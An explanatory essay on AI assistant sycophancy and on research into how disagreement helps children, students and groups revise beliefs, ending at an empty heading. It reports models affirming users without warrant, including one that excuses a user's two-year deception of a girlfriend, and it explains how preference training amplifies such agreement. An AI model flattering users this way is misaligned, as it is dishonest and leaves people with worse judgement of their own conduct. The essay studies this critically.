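# Agreeable AI assistants and the disagreement people need to revise their beliefs

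## The claim and the terms it uses

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tend to agree with the people who use them, often when nothing in the case justifies it. Researchers call this sycophancy. In the Science article *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave thousands of requests for advice and accounts of personal conflicts to eleven language models, the systems behind such assistants. In one exchange, described in Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a user asked whether they were wrong to spend two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model began by saying that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to find out what the relationship was like apart from money.

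The reply describes a deception in the language of a counsellor's case notes and builds an excuse into the description, without saying that the user is right. The girlfriend would probably have described the deception differently.

Some psychologists fear that people who get used to agreeable replies from AI assistants will learn less when other people contradict them, and will tolerate contradiction less. This claim is about effects over months or years, and it rests on several assumptions, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

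### What counts as sycophancy

Early research on the subject tested whether models agree with statements that can be checked, such as a user's claim that Nice is the capital of France. Requests for personal advice have no answer to check against, and a model can flatter the user while contradicting what they literally wrote. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". They define social sycophancy as affirming the user's actions, outlook or self-image, as distinct from agreeing with a factual claim.

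*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, ties sycophancy to the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of "face", the image of themselves that people try to keep up in company. Face has a positive side, the wish for approval, and a negative side, the wish not to be imposed on. A reply can therefore be sycophantic because of what it leaves out. One user in the paper's data had taken some bad falls on a longboard and nearly collided with a car, and asked how to become more fearless. A list of tips would accept the premise that the user should be less afraid. A human adviser answered that the fear was normal and worth heeding.

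Most of the difficulty is in deciding when agreement is "unwarranted", since an assistant that agrees with a user who is right is simply correct. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats support for the user as sycophantic when it replaces independent judgement, so politeness, warmth, fitting empathy and honest agreement do not count. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because somebody has to decide what an independent judgement of a stranger's quarrel would have been. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) raises the further problem that the qualities which make an assistant feel understanding may also make it sycophantic.

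Researchers have not agreed on what counts as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours they found by whether the reply concerns the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it affirms openly or through tone, framing and omission. The experts they surveyed readily accepted open flattery as sycophancy but disagreed about softened feedback. Ye and colleagues use the word for a pattern in a model's output and imply no motive, unlike the dictionary sense, which suggests a courtier with something to gain.

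A company can produce this pattern unintentionally through the way it trains assistants. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to score replies so that the gap between two scores predicts which one people would pick. Training then shifts the assistant towards high-scoring replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what follows if raters tend to prefer replies that endorse a user's mistaken belief. The reward model builds that preference into its scores. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × score) and rescales the results to sum to one, where β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring replies. Suppose, for illustration, that raters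 choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one 60 times in 100, which makes the odds 1.5 to 1, and that the assistant at first agrees with the mistake half the time. If all agreeing replies score alike and all correcting replies score alike, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. The assistant ends up agreeing 60 per cent of the time with β at 1, and about 88 per cent with β at 5. Training reduces agreement if raters favour correction instead, and it has little effect if the assistant almost never endorsed the mistake to begin with.

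### Belief revision and Perry's case for friction

Belief revision means changing what one believes, or how confidently one believes it, in response to evidence or argument. The user in the opening exchange would be revising a belief even if they only went from feeling sure that the pretence was harmless to thinking that it probably was. Not every revision is an improvement, because the person who objects may be wrong. But an objection gives the user a reason to reconsider, which they don't get from an adviser who would have approved of any story.

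Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, made the best-known case for the value of such objections in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a two-page commentary in the same issue of Science as the article by Cheng and colleagues. Social friction is her term for the disagreement, misunderstanding and criticism that come with dealing with other people. She thinks it is useful that people are not perfectly attuned to one another. When others misread us, object and want an explanation, we have to answer them, and so we learn to account for what we did (accountability) and to see it from their point of view (perspective-taking). Over time our sense of right and wrong also develops, which she calls moral growth. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she told Scientific American for its article *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that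 may be affecting your relationships*.

On this view, a sycophantic assistant is the opposite of friction. Perry worries that the more distorted feedback people get, the less they know how to deal with real people. She worries most about the young and the socially isolated, who could end up in an echo chamber that confirms a distorted picture of others, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI flattery undermining our ability to handle criticism, study finds* (2026). Cheng is similarly concerned that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations.

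Perry's argument treats two different losses as one. The first is the loss of a particular lesson, as when the user gets an excuse from the assistant and never hears how the pretence looked to the girlfriend. The second is the loss of the ability to take in her objection when she does make one. Somebody could miss many such lessons and still listen well to the next objection. The argument also assumes that friction is mostly instructive, but some criticism is unfair or cruel, and people may learn from it to avoid the critic.

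### Five links that can fail separately

The fear becomes testable once it is broken into the separate things that would have to be true.

1. **People learn from disagreement.** When someone holds a different answer and defends it, those involved should end up with better-founded beliefs than if they had all agreed from the start. The trouble for experimenters is that a person who disagrees often brings new information as well, or is simply right, and hearing the correct answer may do all the work.
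2. **Tolerance of disagreement depends on practice.** This treats the ability to hear criticism as something like physical fitness, which fades without exercise. It could be more like temperament, fairly settled by adulthood. Repeated disagreement might even wear tolerance down.
3. **Assistants agree more than people do.** A good deal hangs on which people. Cheng and colleagues took part of their human baseline from a Reddit forum where strangers rule on who was in the wrong in a quarrel, and they list the norms of that forum among the limits of their study. A close friend may be much kinder than a forum.
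4. **Their agreement changes judgement.** Flattery can be plentiful and have no effect, if users discount it as they discount a salesman's compliments.
5. **Habitual use changes how people deal with one another.** This could come about in two ways. People may take their troubles to the assistant in place of a friend, a risk that Katherine Atwell, who studies sycophancy at Northeastern University, described to Scientific American as huge. Or they may see their friends as often as before and come to expect from them the ease they get from the assistant.

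The full claim is true only if all five links are true, so it can be quite improbable even if each link is plausible. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 per cent. The links are surely not independent, so the figure only illustrates how quickly doubt adds up.

Some weaker claims could hold even if one step of the full argument is false. If tolerance turned out not to depend on practice, sycophantic assistants could still leave people with worse judgements about particular quarrels, and that would be reason enough to want different assistants. Cody Turner, an ethicist at Bentley University, makes a weaker claim of this kind when he tells Scientific American that sycophancy deprives the user of truth. His objection would stand even if every user remained as good at arguing with friends as before. Assistants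 might also draw people away from their friends just by always being available, without changing anyone's mind.

It also matters which outcome a study measures. The user's judgement may change, so that they feel more in the right about the pretence. Their view of other people may change, for instance if they now find friends tiring or less understanding than the assistant. Their capacity for disagreement may change too, but this would show only when somebody disagrees with them and they handle it worse than before. A questionnaire filled in straight after a chat can measure the change in judgement and perhaps the change in view, but not the change in capacity. Asking people to predict how they would take criticism is a weak substitute for watching them take it.

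### Terms for reading the experiments

*Random assignment* means that chance decides which treatment each participant gets. In the live-chat experiment of Cheng and colleagues, each participant discussed a real past conflict with a model, randomly assigned to be either one instructed to endorse the participant's actions or one instructed to disapprove of them. Simply comparing heavy and light users of agreeable assistants would not separate the assistants' effects from differences that already existed between the users, since people who already dislike criticism may be the ones who seek such assistants out. With random assignment, the two groups differ only by chance before the conversation starts, and these differences tend to even out in a large sample.

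Even with random assignment, what an experiment can show depends on its comparison condition, meaning what it compares the agreeing chatbot with. If one group talks to an approving model and the other to a disapproving one, a difference between the groups may come from the approval, the disapproval or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) therefore separates three designs. Its sycophantic assistant supports the user's views, its neutral assistant offers several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and its challenging assistant questions the user's views and gives counterarguments. All three have the same instructions on tone and format. A neutral assistant is hard to build. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

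*Preregistration* means filing the hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis in a dated record before seeing the data. It helps prevent researchers from choosing which outcomes to emphasise after seeing the results. If a team measures twelve unrelated outcomes and the treatment affects none of them, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one will pass the usual test of statistical significance by accident. Such a result is much less likely to mislead if the team had to name its outcome beforehand. Preregistration does not fix a poor comparison condition or a badly worded question.

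*Cohen's d* is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers scatter. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the group averages differ by 0.3 points, d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring group outscores a random person from the other group about 56 per cent of the time when d is 0.2, and about 71 per cent of the time when d is 0.8.

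Detecting small effects requires large samples. In an earlier version of the Science article, posted under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote that they aimed for 800 participants in the live-chat experiment to detect effects of 0.1 or more. By the standard calculation, two groups of 400 give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, but only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.1. This matters mainly when a study of that size finds no effect, because it could easily have missed a small one.

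Percentage points and per cent are also easy to confuse. Suppose human advisers approve of what someone did in 40 cases out of 100 and an assistant approves in 60. The assistant approves 20 *percentage points* more often, which is the difference between the two rates, and 50 *per cent* more often, which is that difference as a share of the human rate. Cheng and colleagues write that models affirm users who ask for advice a certain per cent "more than humans", but the caption to their chart describes the same figure as a difference from the human baseline, so it is apparently in percentage points.

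Percentage changes in ratings also need care, because they depend on how the scale is numbered. On a scale from 1 to 7, a rise from 4 to 5 is 25 per cent. If the same seven boxes are numbered from 0 to 6, the same answers go from 3 to 4, a rise of 33 per cent.

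## Experiments with children and students who disagree

Since the 1970s, developmental psychologists have tested whether people learn from disagreement, mostly by having young children argue about problems involving glasses of juice and toy houses. Children suit these experiments because their mistakes are predictable, so a psychologist can pair two six-year-olds who will disagree and tell afterwards whether either child's reasoning has improved.

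The experiments grew out of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's idea that children's thinking advances when they encounter a contradiction. A child who expects one thing and sees another, or who has two expectations that can't both be right, must reorganise what they know to resolve the conflict. Disagreement with a playmate can have the same effect. Young children tend to focus on one feature of a situation and assume that their own view is the only possible one, which is hard to keep believing when another child of the same age insists on a different answer. Piaget expected less from disagreement with adults, because a child can settle it by obeying.

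### Glasses of juice and a toy village

The best-known test of this kind of thinking is the conservation task. An experimenter fills two identical glasses with juice to the same height, and the child agrees that they hold the same amount. As the child watches, the experimenter pours the juice from one glass into a taller, narrower one and asks whether there is still the same amount to drink. Most children under about seven say the tall glass has more. Psychologists call children who give this answer non-conservers. Conservers say the amount is the same and can explain that nobody added any juice, or that the new glass is taller but also thinner. Intermediate children waver between the two answers.

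Non-conservers say that the tall glass has more because they look only at the height. Suppose another child looks only at the width and says that the tall glass has less because it is thin. Both children are wrong, but together they have named the two facts needed to solve the problem.

In Geneva, Willem Doise, Gabriel Mugny and Anne-Nelly Perret-Clermont (1975) turned such problems into joint tasks. Children had to agree on a fair way to share out juice, or rebuild a model village together. The researchers hoped to produce sociocognitive conflict, in which people working on the same problem hold different answers and know it. As Perret-Clermont (2022) describes in *Socio-cognitive conflict*, they tested each child alone, let some of the children work with a partner, and tested everyone alone again about a week and about a month later. They paired children who had never met, so that neither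 had a reputation for being clever. The partners' answers differed, but not so much that the children could not follow each other. In some of these studies, the joint work lasted only 8 to 15 minutes.

Only a later test taken alone can show that a child has learned something, because a pair can do better than a single child without either partner learning anything. If 40 per cent of children can solve a problem, and a pair succeeds whenever either partner can, then 64 per cent of randomly formed pairs will solve it. Perret-Clermont also found in these later tests that children could apply the new idea to other tasks. She did not test whether they had become more willing to hear that they were wrong.

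*Disagreement prompts young children's metacognitive reflection* (Langenhoff, 2024) describes an experiment by Mugny and Doise (1978) in which children aged five to eight rebuilt a model alone, then with a partner, then alone again. Children whose partner saw the problem differently improved more than those whose partner saw it the same way. Company and extra practice can't explain the difference, because both groups had them. Copying still could, because a partner who sees the problem differently may see it correctly.

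Several results count against the idea that children improve just by copying their partner. *Conflits et apprentissage. Régulation des conflits sociocognitifs et apprentissage*, a French review by Buchs, Darnon and colleagues, reports that when Mugny and Doise paired children of different levels, the more advanced child often improved as well. For Perret-Clermont, the most striking finding of the early studies is that intermediate children made progress even after working with a non-conserver, who had nothing correct to offer them. But an intermediate child is already close to the right answer and might have improved anyway. The first test may also have taught some children something, because an adult's questions can feel like a contradiction. Perret-Clermont reports that middle-class children in particular often improved while taking it. The finding therefore depends on the comparison with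 children who took the same tests without a partner.

Pairs in which both children are wrong make a cleaner test. Doise and Mugny (1979) seated two children of the same low level on opposite sides of the village. Each wanted to place the houses by their own left and right, so the seating made them disagree, and both later did better working alone. Ames and Murray (1982) replicated the finding that two children with different wrong answers can make progress. Buchs and colleagues report that Ames and Murray also found that a conflict with a real partner helped more than meeting the contradiction alone.

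These findings owe a lot to how the researchers chose the tasks and paired the children. Perret-Clermont writes that they designed both to make conflict likely, and she warns that children do not make progress just because they work together. Non-conservers mostly make the same mistake. If both children point to the tall glass, they have nothing to argue about, and friends who share a mistake will mostly confirm each other in it. In the village task, the seating makes the children disagree.

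### Teenagers with different errors

In *Two wrongs may make a right ... If they argue together!*, Schwarz, Neuman and Biezuner (2000) tested the same idea on low-achieving Grade 10 pupils, who had trouble telling which of two decimal fractions was larger. These mistakes usually follow a rule. Some pupils think that 0.125 is larger than 0.3 because 125 is larger than 3. Others have learned that thousandths are smaller than tenths and conclude that a longer decimal is always smaller.

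The researchers used a questionnaire to work out which rule each of 30 pupils was using. They formed seven pairs whose members had different wrong rules, four whose members shared a wrong rule, and four in which one pupil was right. The pairs worked on a task with six cards, designed to expose these differences, and two days later each pupil filled in a similar questionnaire alone. At least one pupil in each of the seven pairs with different wrong rules now had the right rule. Only one of the four pupils with a correct partner had learned it, and the pairs with a shared wrong rule had not changed.

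The comparison slightly favours the pairs with different errors, because each had two pupils who could improve, while each mixed pair had only one. If every mistaken pupil had an even chance of learning the rule, 75 per cent of the pairs with two mistaken pupils would produce at least one success, against 50 per cent of the mixed pairs. The sample was also very small, though Schwarz and colleagues confirmed the effect with 72 further pupils. I think the calculator is the most informative detail.

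The pupils could use it to test their guesses, so they could find out who was right without relying on who argued better. Schwarz and colleagues list this as a condition of the effect, along with the disagreement and the partners' different strategies.

### Conflict, a correct partner or the giving of reasons

Children can learn from a partner who is wrong, and a correct partner does not guarantee that they learn. In the first decimals experiment, most of the pupils with a correct partner did not learn the rule. Buchs and colleagues cite other studies in which the less advanced child gained less when the more advanced one imposed an answer without explaining it, and was more likely to gain when the partner asked whether the child had understood.

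This suggests that giving reasons is important. Bearison, Magzamen and Filardo (1986) found that only children who had between five and eight conflicts that included explanations during the joint work improved more than a control group. This range may not hold elsewhere, and pairs that quarrel twenty times may differ in many other ways from pairs that quarrel six times. Perret-Clermont is less convinced, writing that an exchange can be useful without a well-conducted explanation or even an immediate solution, as long as it leaves the child puzzled.

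Disagreement is hard to separate from giving reasons because children who disagree start giving them. Langenhoff and her colleagues studied 180 pairs of children aged five to nine, split equally among China, Kenya and the United States. Each pair was given two boxes and could open only one. One child had seen an experimenter hide the prizes, and an experimenter had told the other where they were. In half of the pairs, what the two children had learned conflicted. These pairs gave more reasons than the others in all three countries, although nobody had asked for any.

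Disagreement also seems to help children remember what their reasons are. In *The effect of disagreement on children’s source memory performance* (2021), Mahr, Mascaro and colleagues either let 100 three- and four-year-olds look into a box or told them what was in it. A puppet cat then agreed or disagreed with the child and asked, "How do you know?" The four-year-olds answered more accurately after the cat disagreed, but the three-year-olds did not. Disagreement helped neither age group when the cat asked them to choose between having seen the contents and having been told about them.

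In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) tested how 17 great apes, 72 three-year-olds and 42 five-year-olds responded to disagreement without discussion or reasons. An experimenter put a reward into one of two boxes while the participant and a partner watched. In some trials, the experimenter used a hidden compartment and a second reward so that the partner saw the reward in the other box and chose that one. The partner always chose first, and the participant could then look inside the boxes before choosing or choose at once. Children of both ages looked more often when the partner had contradicted them, while the apes seemed to ignore the contradiction. The apes did notice their partners, since they followed the partner's choice 63 per cent of the time when they knew nothing about where the reward was, compared with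 50 per cent for guessing.

In a companion experiment the contradiction came from the boxes, which had lenses in their windows that made one reward look larger from the first side and smaller from the second. This time the apes and the five-year-olds checked more often, but the three-year-olds did not. The contrast between the groups was statistically reliable only when O'Madagain and colleagues analysed the two experiments together. Still, it supports Piaget's hunch that another person can unsettle a young child when the facts alone do not. A silent contradiction was enough to make children look again, but the experiment did not test whether they learned anything lasting from looking.

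### How far children change their minds

An objection can make somebody less sure of an answer without making them drop it. Langenhoff and her colleagues measured this in two experiments, each with 68 children aged four to six. The children tried to work out which toys made a machine play music. They saw two toys tested, both blue squares, so they could not know whether colour or shape mattered. Each child picked one explanation and rated their confidence from 1 (really not sure) to 4 (really sure). An adult then agreed or disagreed, and the child rated their confidence again.

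When the adult knew no more than the child, average confidence fell from 3.24 to 3.03 after disagreement and rose from 3.26 to 3.40 after agreement. Neither change was significant on its own, but the difference between the groups was. When the experimenter introduced the adult as an expert, confidence fell from 3.53 to 2.41 after disagreement and rose from 3.09 to 3.56 after agreement. Children who had heard the expert disagree also spent longer trying to open a box that held the answer, an average of 64 seconds compared with 38.

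The children's rise in confidence after agreement is relevant to agreeable assistants. These children had no good grounds for their belief, and they became surer of it because a supposed expert shared it. That was reasonable if they thought the adult was judging independently. But the experimenters had told the adult to agree with whatever the child said, so the agreement was not evidence about the toys.

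An ideal listener would weigh the evidence on each side rather than give way to every objection. *Children's developing ability to adjust their beliefs reasonably in light of disagreement* (Langenhoff, Engelmann and Srinivasan, 2023) reports two experiments on this with 218 children and adults. In the first, witnesses told participants where a runaway rabbit had gone. A character in the story who had heard from other witnesses then disagreed. Participants could keep their belief, adopt the character's, or say they were unsure and needed more information. The table gives the share who chose the response that best fitted the evidence.

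| Witnesses for the participant's view and for the other view | Response that fits the evidence | Ages 4–6 | Ages 7–9 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | Keep the belief | 43% | 76% | 84% |
| 1 and 3 | Adopt the other belief | 79% | 76% | 83% |
| 2 and 2 | Ask for more information | 21% | 53% | 79% |

In the middle row, the youngest children seem as sensible as the adults, but they also often changed their minds in the other situations. Even when the witnesses favoured their belief three to one, 41 per cent of them adopted the other belief. The four-year-olds in particular seem to have simply believed whoever contradicted them, which is a reasonable rule for someone surrounded by better-informed people. In the second experiment, participants who said "not sure" could question more witnesses. This time, 41 per cent of the four- to six-year-olds chose that option when the evidence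 was equal, about twice as many as when it was not.

Children also respond to the quality of a reason. In *How children revise their beliefs in light of reasons*, four- and five-year-olds considered both their own evidence and a partner's reasons for disagreeing. As Langenhoff describes the procedure, children with good evidence about which box held a reward hardly ever switched when a puppet preferred the other box for its colour, but sometimes did when the puppet said it had seen the reward there. Children who had only guessed almost always switched, whatever the reason.

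Children can therefore weigh an objection by about age five, and they get better at it through childhood. Langenhoff believes that practice in disagreeing builds this ability, but she notes that her experiments show only the immediate effects of disagreement and that the claim about development still needs testing. Older children also have better memories and more patience during experiments, which could explain some of the improvement.

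### Three ways of handling a contradiction

The same objection can lead one person to reconsider and another to defend their answer more firmly. According to Buchs and colleagues, whose group includes the social psychologists Céline Darnon and Fabrizio Butera, people who are contradicted may wonder whether their answer is right and whether they are less able than the person who contradicts them. Their response depends on which doubt occupies them and on what they want from the situation.

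When people disagree, those who want to understand the problem tend to weigh both ideas and look for an answer that accounts for both. Psychologists call this epistemic regulation, and it is the response that usually leads to learning. Those who want to look competent defend their own answer and try to show that the other person is wrong. Those who are afraid of looking incompetent give in and adopt the other person's answer without examining it. This can look like open-mindedness because they have changed their stated view, but they have learned little. Giving in is especially common when the partners are unequal, as when a child works with an adult.

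Darnon, Butera and a colleague tested part of this account by varying how a partner disagreed. Students read a text and exchanged answers by computer with a fictitious partner who always disagreed. The partner focused on the content with some students, using phrases such as "I wonder whether the answer should be", and told others outright that they were wrong. The first group did better on a later test of the text.

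Students' goals matter too. In other experiments, researchers told some students that they were there to learn and told others to perform better than most. Those who were there to learn scored higher on a test of what they had learned, but only when their partner disagreed with them. Talking to somebody who agrees may therefore do little harm to people who mainly want to look clever, but more to those who want to understand.

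Teachers can create the useful kind of conflict through constructive controversy, a method that David and Roger Johnson developed. Four students split into two pairs, which prepare and defend opposite positions. The pairs then swap sides, and all four write a joint conclusion. Buchs and colleagues report that these students were more curious, looked for more information and understood the various positions better than students told to avoid conflict and agree quickly. They also thought better of one another. Debates with a declared winner brought smaller benefits.

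Hostile disagreement can be worse than none. Monteil and Chambres (1990) found that students performed better when a partner contradicted them but affirmed their competence, and did worse than students working alone when the partner questioned their competence. In studies by Dean Tjosvold and colleagues, people whose partner had attacked their competence were more distressed and more closed-minded, and thought less of the partner. In Baron (1988), students who received vague criticism that blamed poor work on their personal failings were angrier and more eager to avoid the critic than students who received constructive criticism. These results complicate Perry's defence of friction, because much everyday criticism is closer to the vague, personal criticism in Baron's study than to a polite query about the text.

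Children do not generally choose to talk to somebody who disagrees. In a conference paper, Blakey, Ransom and Ronfard describe showing adults and children aged four to eight videos of a child who wanted to learn more about something and could ask either a child who agreed or one who disagreed. Adults recommended the child who disagreed in 61 per cent of cases, and children did so in 39 per cent. Across all ages, the figure was 68 per cent for questions without a known answer, such as whether an object would float, but 35 per cent for moral beliefs. These were beliefs like "it is wrong to steal", on which someone who disagrees has little to teach. A quarrel with a friend is seldom so clear-cut, though it may feel that way to the person asking for advice.

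## Devil's advocates and real dissenters in adult groups

Adults easily find reasons for what they already believe and seldom look hard for reasons against it. Psychologists have usually treated this as a flaw in human reasoning, but Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that it makes sense if people evolved to reason with one another. On their argumentative theory, the function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to judge the arguments others make. A speaker trying to persuade has little use for objections to their own case, while a listener has good reason to be strict because a bad argument could mislead them.

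If this is right, a person thinking alone mostly collects support for their first idea and ends up surer of it. Two people who disagree do better because each scrutinizes claims the other accepted. Two people who agree do hardly better than one person, since neither has much motive to look for mistakes.

Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that people often construct arguments for answers they reached by intuition. But he argues that even if reasoning began as a tool for argument, people now also use it to reflect and to weigh the consequences of a decision. His view makes it more plausible that people can raise objections themselves when nobody else does, which Mercier and Sperber would expect them to do badly.

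### A card puzzle, alone and in groups

Striking evidence that groups correct mistakes comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The player must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

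Most people choose the A, or the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Turning over the 4 is pointless, since the rule allows an even number behind a consonant too. People seem to pick the cards that the rule mentions and forget to look for a card that could prove it false.

Only 10 to 20 per cent of people solve the puzzle alone. When David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) had students discuss it in small groups, 70 to 80 per cent solved it (reported in Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014, *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*). Other researchers found smaller improvements, including a rise from 9 to 50 per cent in an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007).

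As with the pairs of children, some of this improvement could come from members who already knew the answer. But if 15 per cent of people solve the puzzle alone, and a single solver always convinces the others, only 56 per cent of groups of five will get it right. Moshman and Geil's groups did better, which suggests that some of them found an answer no member had started with.

### Whether people follow the argument or the confidence

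A right answer might also spread because people follow whoever sounds most confident, and people who are right tend to be more confident. That would weaken the case for disagreement, because confident people are sometimes wrong. In Zarnoth and Sniezek's (1997) experiment with easy mathematical problems, the more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and 7 of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

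Trouche and colleagues first tested whether an argument changes people's answers without any display of confidence. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. After answering, each student read a printed explanation from an earlier participant, with no hint of how sure that person had been. Students changed their answer in 18 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and read a correct explanation, and in none of the 35 cases where they were right and read a wrong one.

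In the next experiment, 215 people online answered a puzzle. Paul is married and is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of the 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading the argument for yes, and 62 of them could then explain it correctly. The more confident half were no less likely to change their minds than the less confident half (42 per cent compared with 36 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance).

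Trouche and colleagues then had 98 Swiss students try the same puzzle alone and afterwards in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22 to 63 per cent. In 11 of the groups they analysed, at least one member had solved it beforehand. All 11 adopted that answer, even though in four of them the most confident member had been wrong. The students then worked alone on two new versions. The correct answer to one was "cannot be determined", so nobody could get both right by repeating "yes". Thirty-nine per cent got both right. Many had evidently understood the argument rather than just gone along with the group.

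Trouche and colleagues gave 10-year-olds three arithmetic problems, and confidence mattered more in one of them, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales. The right answer prevailed in only 8 of the 13 groups where a child had it. The researchers suggest that children who have understood such a problem may still find it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

Anyone can check the answers to all these puzzles once they have seen the reasoning. Nobody can prove in that way who was at fault in a quarrel or which flat to rent, so disagreement about such questions has to help in another way, such as by bringing out facts.

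### Groups whose members each hold part of the evidence

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), groups of three students acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four candidates for a pilot's job. Each candidate had ten attributes, some good, such as being able to concentrate for long periods, and some bad, such as a reputation as a know-it-all. Candidate C was clearly the best, but the researchers divided the facts among the members so that none of them could see this alone.

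| Candidate | All ten facts | The six facts that each member read |
|---|---|---|
| C | 7 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| A, B and D | 4 good, 6 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

All three members read the same four good points about candidate A, but each read a different two of A's six bad points, so A looked good to everybody. For C, everybody read all three bad points and the same one good point, and each member read a different two of the six remaining good points. In this arrangement, which psychologists call a hidden profile, the group can find the best candidate only if its members share what they know.

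The students named their favourite before the discussion, and the researchers used these preferences to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed. They analysed 135 groups. All 19 groups whose members had read every fact chose C. When all three members initially favoured the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7 per cent) chose C. When the members disagreed but nobody favoured C, 12 of 46 groups (26 per cent) chose C. When one member favoured C, 26 of 42 groups (62 per cent) chose C.

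The 12 groups that found C without an initial supporter are the most instructive, because nobody in them could have copied the right answer. Disagreement seems to have helped by making people talk for longer. Groups that disagreed discussed the candidates for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. More of the facts in C's favour came up as a result. In one group that agreed, the members learned that they all preferred the same person and finished without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

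It is easy to imagine a user and an agreeable assistant having that conversation.

The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence about puzzles. The difference between 7 and 26 per cent was only just statistically significant, and about three-quarters of the groups that disagreed without a supporter of C still chose badly. The researchers also sorted students by preference, so they could not assign them to every condition entirely at random. Students who favoured C even when their information made it look unpromising may, for instance, have been unusually careful readers. An earlier experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) found no benefit, with 12 per cent of groups meant to disagree succeeding, compared with 24 per cent of those meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues blame the set-up, because by their count at most 15 of the 57 groups held the intended preferences.

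### An assigned opponent and a sincere one

A group whose members all agree could assign one of them to object. The Catholic Church did this from 1587, when it created the office of devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints. Many companies now use the technique in meetings. It appeals to groups because they can hear objections without anyone having to quarrel.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that devil's advocacy works. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes two experiments that compared devil's advocates with authentic dissenters, people who hold the view they argue for. In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on one of eight compensation bands, which rose in steps of $75,000. Everybody favoured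 less than $150,000. The messages each participant read were prewritten. Some participants read that all the others agreed with them, while the rest read messages in which one person argued for a high sum. Some of this second group believed that this was the person's real opinion, and others believed that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate, but they all read the same arguments.

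Afterwards, the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter wrote more thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts defending their original position than those who had faced a sincere dissenter. Facing a devil's advocate seems to have helped them convince themselves that they had been right.

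Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then tested three versions of the devil's advocate against an authentic dissenter. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the same scripted objections in every condition. In one version, the other members did not know what the devil's advocate thought. In another, they knew that she privately agreed with them. In the third, they knew that she believed what she was arguing, so she differed from the authentic dissenter only in having been assigned the role. The participants then listed as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the authentic dissenter produced more solutions and more creative ones. None of the three devil's advocates made a significant difference.

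In her account, Nemeth says which condition did best but not by how much. Her measures also don't show whether the groups made good decisions. Writing down arguments on both sides is promising, but the group might still award the wrong sum, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues question whether more creative solutions are necessarily better.

A third comparison, *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002), used 201 employees and managers with experience of such decisions, in groups of three. In some groups all the members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers tested whether a group would look mainly for information that supported the option it already preferred. Real disagreement was better at preventing this than a devil's advocate.

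Confidence helped to explain the result, but in the other experiment confident people gave way to a good argument as readily as others did. Agreement may make people too sure to look for objections without making them less responsive to objections that others raise. The comparison is loose, because one experiment used a logic puzzle and the other a business decision. If it holds, the main risk for a person whose assistant always agrees is that they won't hear the objections at all.

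### Why acting the part may not be enough

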